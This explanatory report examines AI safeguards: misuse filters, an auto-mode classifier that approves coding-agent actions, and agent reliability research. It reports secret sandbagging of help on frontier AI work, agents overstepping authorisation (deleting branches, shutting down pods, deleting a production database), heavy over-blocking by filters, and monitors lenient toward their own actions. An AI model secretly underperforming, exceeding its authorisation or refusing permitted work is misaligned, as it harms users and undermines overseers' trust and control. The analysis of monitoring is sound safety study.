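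The fallback is therefore safe only while the older model isn't capable enough to help with dangerous requests. Anthropic has to recheck this whenever it changes the fallback, as it did for biology when it moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

With 50,000 false alarms a day, suspending every account after one flag would hit about 530 senders of harmless messages for each sender of a dangerous one. Having people review every flag for two minutes would take about 1,670 hours a day. Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag. The testers of the 2026 system made about 114 attempts an hour, while an ordinary user in the example triggers one flag in 200 days. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, which is partly why Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days.

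Virologists and security testers would also be flagged repeatedly, because their legitimate requests can be identical to an attacker's. A better classifier can't solve this, because the requests differ only in who is asking and with whose permission. Vetting users before giving them access provides that information. Anthropic has verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity, whose members get models with fewer restrictions. If such programmes admitted the users who trigger half of all false alarms, the number of false alarms would halve without any change to the threshold. However, vetted access also makes a stolen or dishonestly obtained account much more valuable.

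### Complaints about over-blocking

Fable 5's filters drew complaints as soon as the model came out. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, reported that Anthropic's coding tool could switch to the weaker model on the first message, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. But *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that its writer had hardly ever triggered the filters. Both experiences are consistent with the filters triggering in under 5% of sessions on average, if the false alarms are concentrated in a few professions.

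The filters also lowered benchmark scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56%. A switch to Opus 4.8 can't explain such a drop, since even the much older Opus 4 scored 74%. The testers probably counted blocked questions as wrong, in which case the filter blocked about 40% of the questions. For Fable 5.1, paddo attributes a 5.1-point loss on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, to cybersecurity filters acting on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

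The angriest reaction was to a hidden response. When people asked for help developing frontier AI models, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened help without telling them. The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the release, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). The company replaced the hidden response with a visible switch to an Opus model.

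A visible switch seems clearly better than a secretly worse answer, even though attackers who can see each block learn which attempts to abandon. When most flags are wrong, most of the people who get the worse answer are harmless, and they may rely on it.

Anthropic replied to the other complaints that it had chosen broad filters on purpose. Without them, it would have had to delay the release by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with help from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Most questions about symptoms and laboratory results now get through, while those on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

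## Approving a coding agent's actions: a classifier that replaced the human click

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands on someone's computer to complete a programming task. It can do damage that a chatbot can't, such as deleting a database when the user only wanted a folder tidied. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before most actions, so the agent was the primary actor and the person who clicked "allow" was the safety net.

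In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. At first it was an option, meant mainly for people who would otherwise have turned off the permission prompts. In August it became the default. The classifier is a safety net in both roles, but as the default it replaces a human check, like an AI in breast screening that goes from extra reader to replacement reader.

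### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the prompts. The rate was 97% in a later count. Such a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

Users' settings are evidence that the permission prompts wore people down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had turned off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach, is a safer way to avoid prompts, but users have to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need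 the network break the isolation.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview and still recommended running it in isolated environments. On August 14 it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Hall's *PSA* (2026). Also in August, Anthropic extended the same mechanism to an agent that clicks and types in a web browser (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. According to Anthropic's documentation, by November it was also the starting mode for Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Users can still switch to manual approval.

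### Three tiers and two stages

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, plus whatever the user's own rules allow. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, which programmers can usually undo with version control, software that keeps earlier versions. The classifier reviews only the third tier, which contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode suspends very broad user rules, such as one that lets any Python program run, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

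The classifier is a language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now Sonnet 5 by default. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, since a web page could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the company's test of dangerous actions. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

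The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured the results on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented ones) |
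|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is *overeager* if the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised. In one example, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code project), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server.

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage has flagged. It clears about 95% of the false alarms but also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. At these rates, the first stage alone would stop 934 of the 1,000 dangerous commands in the million-command example and raise about 84,900 false alarms. Both stages together would stop 830 and raise about 4,000 false alarms. Dropping the second stage would therefore catch 104 more dangerous commands but add about 780 false alarms for each one.

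The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is small because it includes only dangerous actions that Claude tried in real sessions and that were either refused by an employee or flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

Even so, the 17% is more informative than the 5.7% because it is the share of the agent's real mistakes that the classifier missed. The two sets also contain different kinds of danger, which may explain part of the gap.

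In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

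### Why false alarms cost little

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, and the user may never notice it. If every false alarm ended the task, even a rate of 0.4% would add up over a long task.

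The limit of 20 blocks is another reason to have the second stage. With both stages, 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, so a harmless session reaches the limit after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. With the first stage alone, it would reach the limit after about 235, and the user would have to answer prompts again.

Because a block causes little disruption, Anthropic can block whole categories of action by default, including changes to live systems and commands that would discard unsaved work. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action. "You can force-push" is too vague, for example, because it leaves out which branch the agent may overwrite.

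As with chatbot filters, retries give a dangerous action more chances to get through, but an agent, unlike an attacker, usually tries something safer after being blocked. The miss rate for single actions therefore doesn't show how often a session ends in harm.

The number of blocks doesn't show whether the classifier is stopping harmful actions, because false alarms count as blocks too. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and 26 reviewed actions per session, about 10% of entirely harmless sessions would also include a block.

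### What to compare 17% with

Anthropic proposed judging whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable by what the user would do otherwise. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has turned off all permission checks and so misses every dangerous action, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each one. Anthropic also said that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

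This is a sensible test, and it implies that auto mode makes users safer unless they would catch more than about 83% of overeager actions themselves. While auto mode was optional, users could decide for themselves whether they were that careful. A default also applies to people who never open the settings, some of whom review carefully or work on systems where a mistake would do serious damage. So to justify making auto mode the default, Anthropic needed to know how well typical users review actions.

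### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. The totals and the two counts of disagreements it published give the full table:

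| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

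The table also shows whether a person would be a useful second check. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped 13.6% of these too, or about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were evidently harder for people as well. With so few catches, the 95% interval for the 5% rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The rate could be even less certain if the study used only a few different commands, since one or two that fooled almost everyone would have a large effect.

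Adding a tester behind the classifier only lowers the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%. At these rates, to stop about six more dangerous commands, people would have to review the roughly 995,000 of the million commands that the classifier had allowed. The reverse order works much better, because the classifier stopped 800 of the 910 commands that testers had approved. So someone who insists on approving every action by hand would benefit greatly from adding the classifier.

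These results probably apply best to routine approvals. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they knew the systems less well than the owner of a company's database would. A person who sees only two or three important prompts a day may also pay more attention than someone on their fiftieth that hour. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can set rules that always require their approval for certain commands, even in auto mode. Reviewing selected commands seems a much better use of their attention than approving every one.

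The 11% miss rate in this study also shouldn't replace the earlier 17%, because the study used clearly dangerous commands, whereas Claude's own overeager actions often look like reasonable ways to finish the job.

### Harm in real sessions

Auto mode has stopped serious mistakes inside Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Such cases don't show how many mistakes the classifier misses.

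Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with sessions that used auto mode. Its safety systems had already flagged all of them for review, and the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

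These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they also depend on how often sessions get flagged. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and 63 in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, so they may well get flagged more often.

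The users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so people working on live systems, where mistakes are more severe whichever mode is used, may have kept manual approval. The AI rater's results may also be biased towards auto mode. If the rater misjudges consent in the same way as the classifier, it will record some unauthorised actions as requested and leave them out of the count. The comparison is consistent with the claim that auto mode is safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the study of testers. A company could settle the question by randomly assigning users to one mode or the other and counting harm in all sessions.

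Anthropic also commissioned a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with all permission checks off, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop. The 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.4% if all the runs are independent, but about 4% if only the scenarios are.

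### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks

The first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave a far worse result. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs on company systems: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. Each request made the user's aim clear but could leave open which items the agent should touch, how many, or how risky the change was. Claude carried out 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

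Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the overall counts. Combined with the paper's separate rates for actions that reached the classifier, they show where the misses came from:

| | Went too far | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 27 | 22 |
| Classifier allowed it | 64 | 47 |
| File edit that skipped the classifier | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

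Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. For example, when the usual command-line tool for removing old build files was unavailable, Claude instead edited the files that recorded the system's state. Auto mode skips review on the assumption that edits inside the project are easy to undo. That is true of ordinary code, but an edited settings file may change a live service before anyone reviews the edit.

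The other 64 misses were actions the classifier reviewed and allowed. It missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it reviewed, so the unreviewed edits explain only about 11 percentage points of the 81%. Most of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic had found that its classifier is worst at judging whether a vague request covers a particular action, and Ji and colleagues tested almost only such cases. They say the two figures come from different workloads and do not contradict each other.

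The classifier also seemed to react to how alarming an action looked. Auto mode missed 94.4% of excessive actions when the request concerned a single item, compared with 77.6% when it concerned the largest group. Deleting one wrong item without permission can look harmless, even if it is the company's only copy. Auto mode also blocked 34.8% of authorised actions on high-risk systems, compared with 9.2% on low-risk ones.

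The miss rate in everyday work depends on how often users give vague instructions, so it is neither the 17% found on Anthropic's 52 cases nor the 81% found in the stress test. If a quarter of Claude's dangerous actions came from requests like those in the stress test and the rest resembled the 52 cases, the miss rate would be about 33%.

Vague instructions also make agents act dangerously more often. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and two other coding agents 2,208 requests with varying amounts of detail and turned off confirmation prompts. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The agents were barely more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would be widespread and irreversible. An approver therefore has more dangerous actions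 to catch in the same situations where it misses more of them. Users can reduce both the dangerous actions and the misses by naming exactly what the agent may change.

Anthropic has improved auto mode since the stress test in April. The classifier now receives information on whether there is unsaved work that a command could discard, and whether a destination for code is public or private. In a pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, changes to the classifier lowered its miss rate on invented attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real use. The figure is an even weaker guide to how the classifier handles ambiguous requests, so somebody should repeat the stress test on the current version.

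### When one Claude checks another

In auto mode, the agent and the classifier are usually both Claude models. If both misinterpret what a user meant in the same way, the agent will go too far and the classifier will approve the action.

How a developer sets up the check can make a model more lenient toward its own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate the risk or correctness of actions. The models were more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when the same action appeared in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted unsafe instruction. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and more reasoning didn't reliably help.

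Auto mode should avoid most of this bias because its classifier runs separately and doesn't read the agent's commentary. The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had just produced, so a developer who tests a self-checking model only on other models' mistakes may overestimate how well it catches its own. This is another reason to value Anthropic's 52 real cases.

A fresh conversation doesn't remove errors that come from similar training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It also found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored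 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

Using a classifier from another company would probably help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, coming from the same company raised the chance that they gave the same wrong answer by only about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on another, after controlling for factors such as accuracy.

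Adding more classifiers has a similar limit. Hossain and colleagues calculated that three leading models from different companies provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models provided as much as 1.9, and adding five small open-weight models raised that to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the small models were wrong much more often.

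Even a different type of AI may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a model built for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. Literal reading of the instructions, similar training or disagreement among the human raters could each have contributed, but the data couldn't show which did.

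None of these studies measured approval of commands, so they can't give a miss rate for auto mode. The 17% miss rate on Anthropic's 52 cases already includes the effect of shared errors. Running the same classifier on overeager actions by another company's agent would show how much of the 17% comes from Claude checking Claude, if the two sets of actions were equally hard to judge.

### Checking what a command does

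Giving the approver evidence that the agent didn't have can also reduce shared errors. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. An approver that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart, however capable it is.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built an approver called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox first. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and whether it tried to use the network. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the previous state and tells the agent why.

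In 102 test tasks where a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites an important file, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these. Approvers that read only text tended to block both versions or neither. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the gap was smaller, with harm in 6.7% under Caper and at least 14.8% under the other systems.

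One of the six systems was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its score doesn't measure Anthropic's product. The comparison is still useful because Caper used the same OpenAI model to make its decisions. When Wu and colleagues ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's classifier, harm occurred in 6.9% of the tasks with hidden damage, compared with at least 35.3% for auto mode. Because the agent and the approving model were the same, most of the improvement must have come from observing what the commands did.

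Caper can undo only what happens inside its sandbox, so it blocks outgoing network connections. It can't do a trial run of a command that deletes a customer's data from a remote server, because the data would be gone before the approver reached a decision. The approver has to judge such commands from their text and whatever it can find out in advance, or ask the person who owns the data.

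## Agents that carry out whole tasks

Even if an approver judges every command correctly, an agent can still fail a task by fixing the wrong bug or missing a file. Someone who hands over a whole task needs the finished work to be right, which requires the agent to get many steps right in a row.

### How errors add up

If a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole task right with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will therefore complete about 37% of 100-step tasks correctly. To complete 90% of them, it can get only about one step in 950 wrong, and to complete 99%, about one in 10,000.

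A safety net's errors don't multiply across steps the way a primary actor's do. An approver that stops one dangerous command has helped, even if it misses the next one. A primary actor that gets 99 steps right and one wrong may fail the whole task.

The formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, but agents can often repair their mistakes. A coding agent can run the project's tests and correct the code if one fails. If the agent in the example finds and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps leave a lasting error, and it finishes 82% of its tasks instead of 37%. But the agent is then its own safety net, so it will tend to overlook errors that come from misreading the task. It also can't take back an email or restore a file that has no copy.

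The formula also assumes that every step is equally hard. If the average stays at 99%, but 98 of the 100 steps never fail and the other two succeed half of the time, the agent finishes 25% of its tasks. Differences between tasks raise the completion rate instead. If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent gets 99.9% of steps right in the easy ones and 98.1% in the hard ones, it finishes 90% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 53% overall.

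TinyFish's *The exponent borrows two things nobody has measured* calls the usual calculation "directionally right" but objects that it needs a single success rate per step, which nobody has. Success rates on tasks of different lengths suggest that this objection matters a lot.

### Longer tasks in practice

The research organisation METR estimates *time horizons* for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model measured by February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

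METR estimates that a model that succeeds on 80% of 63-minute tasks succeeds on 50% of 14.5-hour tasks. If the model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, it would succeed on only about 5% of the longer tasks. The drop with length is much smaller than that, probably because some tasks are hard for the model however short they are, and because it repairs some of its mistakes on long ones.

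OpenAI's figures for its own researchers show the same pattern. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If errors simply compounded, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so the 46% in October would fall to about 21% instead of 35%. But researchers choose what to delegate, and they may do the long tasks that look difficult themselves. OpenAI also warns that changes in what researchers delegated may explain part of the improvement since March.

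METR's figures also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). After the revision, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If both of Opus 4.6's horizons kept doubling at that pace, the best models of December 2026 would reach about 136 hours at 50% success and 10 hours at 80%.

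Such long horizons are hard to check. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that models' AI R&D abilities were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Neither horizon sets a high enough standard for unattended work, since a model still fails one task in five at its 80% horizon. METR fits a curve to its results, and extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about nine seconds. That figure is hardly credible and mostly shows that the data can't support extrapolating that far. A company that needs 99% reliability has to measure it on its own tasks.

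### Five runs of the same task

A success rate also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed if it tried the same task again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks and ran every task five times. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, files and code. In the other, τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

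They measured four aspects of reliability:

| Aspect | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar steps and similar cost each time | Five identical runs |
| Robustness | Coping with failed tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | Success rate compared with undisturbed runs |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its own answer from 0 to 100 |
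| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | GPT-4o reads a record of each run |

An agent's score for consistent outcomes on one task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. If an agent solves a task in four of five runs, *p* is 0.8 and the score is 0.36. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. An airline agent that approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice scores 0.04. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

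With only five runs, the score tends to be a little too high. An agent that succeeds at random half of the time should score zero, but it will sometimes get four or five matching results by luck, and its average score is 0.2.

Two agents with the same success rate can have opposite scores. Suppose agent A always solves the same six tasks out of ten, while agent B solves every task 60% of the time. A's consistency score is 1 and B's, over many runs, is 0.04. The difference also shows up in two common measures, *pass@k*, the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries, and *pass^k*, the chance of succeeding every time. If B's tries are independent, they are 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and *p*ᵏ for each task. For five tries:

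| | Average success | At least once in five | All five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Agent B is much better if someone can easily recognise a correct result, because they can let it try five times and keep a result that works. If no one can, Agent A is better, because its owner can learn which six tasks it handles and use it only for those. A developer who advertises only the 99% is therefore assuming that someone else will pick out the correct result.

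### Why reliability rose less than accuracy

Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. This score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well. Rewording a request hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where an agent that interprets a question slightly differently may start a different search. Newer models were better *calibrated*, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user find the wrong answers.

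The consistency formula may explain part of the slow rise. If a better model solves a task in four of five runs and an older model never solves it, the better model's consistency score for that task is 0.36, while the older model's is 1. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they know several ways to solve a problem, but small models may also fail more consistently.

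The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover few of the jobs people give to agents. All models ran in the same surrounding software on each benchmark, so a product such as Claude Code might do better or worse. GPT-4o's safety judgements may contain errors. The newest models tested came out in April and May 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6.

Mistakes in a benchmark can distort measurements of reliability as well as accuracy. On τ-bench, leaving out the 24 faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that gives a correct answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

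Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability is worth measuring alongside accuracy, because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. They agree that measuring it would be redundant for a model that is always right, since such a model is automatically consistent. But current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

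The reply is convincing, but it becomes less so for consistency as accuracy rises. At 90% accuracy, the consistency score can be anything from 0.64 to 1, while at 99% it can't fall below 0.96. However, high accuracy doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. An agent can also break a rule while completing a task, for example by changing a booking without checking who is asking.

### A useful assistant at 90%

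How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate may be enough for a useful assistant but not for an agent that works alone, if nobody can predict which tasks it will get wrong. This is clearly right when the agent pays invoices or changes a hospital's records, but less clearly right when its mistakes are easy to undo.

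Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and having an employee review each one costs $1. If the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong, the shop spends $10 on reviews for each error. Even if the employee catches every error, reviewing is worth it only if a wrong refund costs the shop more than $10 on average. If most errors are overpayments of a dollar or two, an agent that is right 90% of the time is acceptable without review.

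Automatic checks can also make an agent that is right 90% of the time good enough. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, a test accepts all correct results and rejects 95% of wrong ones, and the agent tries again after each rejection. Then 99.4% of the accepted results will be correct. The unpredictable failures that Rabanser and colleagues worry about are an advantage here, because another attempt will probably succeed.

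Retrying works badly for tasks the agent can't do at all, because every result is wrong and the agent keeps trying until one passes the test. After 14 attempts, there is about an even chance that a wrong result has passed. Limiting the agent to two or three attempts before the task goes to a person prevents most of these errors.

Even as an assistant, an agent is useful only if the user notices its errors and can check its work quickly. In Anthropic's study of auto mode, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If the user must redo every failed task from scratch, delegating saves time only if the checking time, as a percentage of the time the user would need to do the task, is lower than the agent's success rate. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, checking a three-hour task would have to take less than about 83 minutes. This calculation leaves out the cost of the agents, a median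 of $2,400 per researcher per day in October at list prices.

Averages also hide large differences between types of work. EconoTimes reports that from August to mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts to write code for running and serving models. By the same rule, delegating the writing of that code saves time only if checking it takes less than a quarter of the time needed to write it.

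An agent that monitors a training run is a safety net. If it fails, the researchers are usually no worse off, as long as they still check the run themselves. An agent that writes serving code is a primary actor, and a mistake could reach every user of the model. OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring, where an error usually matters less.

Some failures are also hard to count. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement in interviews and complained about "AI slop". An agent can run an experiment without a mistake and still waste a week if the experiment wasn't worth running.

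### A deleted database

In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions not to. In a success rate, this would count as one failed task, the same as a wrongly formatted answer.

An agent that fails less often can do more harm. Suppose one agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and each mistake takes ten minutes to fix. Another gets only 1% wrong, but one in ten of its mistakes deletes data that takes 80 hours to rebuild, and the rest take ten minutes each to fix. Over 1,000 tasks, the first agent's 100 mistakes take about 17 hours to fix, while the second agent's ten take about 82.

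Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how often agents break rules separately from how severe the violations are. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide rare disasters. But their combined safety score can hide them too. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high) and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets 0.99, and so does one that destroys data in 1% of them. Because a deleted database counts only four times as much as a minor violation, a buyer should ask for the number of high-severity violations separately.

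Rabanser and colleagues also conclude that their tests could have revealed the weakness in Replit's assistant before its release, which seems too confident. If an agent deletes a database in one task out of 1,000, running the 26 airline tasks five times each would have only a 12% chance of revealing it. A better test would use tasks in which deleting the database looks like the easiest way to finish. Testers could then reword the ban in many ways, as the researchers suggest, and count how often the agent breaks it.

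The severity of a mistake also depends on what the agent can reach. If it works on a copy of the database, it can't delete the live one, and a recent backup can turn a permanent loss into a few hours of downtime. Both measures reduce how accurate the agent has to be.

### From the sandbox to unattended work

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a sandbox to real work. They don't suggest specific numbers, which makes sense because an acceptable score depends on the job. It also depends on whether a person will still review the work, so an organisation needs separate tests for supervised and unattended use:

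| Decision | What to measure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start supervised work | Serious rule violations the agent attempts in the sandbox | Reviewers will miss some of them |
| Stop reviewing every task | Errors in the work before anyone corrects it | After this, nobody will correct most of them |
| Continue without review | Errors in a random sample, and every serious incident | The tasks and the software will change |

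A supervised agent that fails half of its tasks may still save enough time to be worth deploying outside the sandbox, but one that occasionally tries to delete live data is dangerous even with a reviewer. Testers should therefore count forbidden attempts even when the sandbox blocks them, and repeat the tests with reworded instructions and broken tools.

The shop can calculate how rare serious errors must be before the refund agent works unattended. Suppose it sends every refund above $500 to a supervisor, so that a serious error costs at most $500. If each review costs $1, dropping reviews saves money once serious errors occur in fewer than 0.2% of refunds. By the rule of three, the shop would need 1,500 reviewed refunds without a serious error to show that the error rate is this low. It should also submit some requests several times, because two customers with the same claim should get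 the same answer.

The shop has to judge the agent's work as it was before the employee corrected it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks count as successes for an assistant, but they don't show that the agent could have finished alone. Some interventions were probably unnecessary, so counting them all as failures would be too strict, but it is safer than counting too few when the next step is to remove the person.

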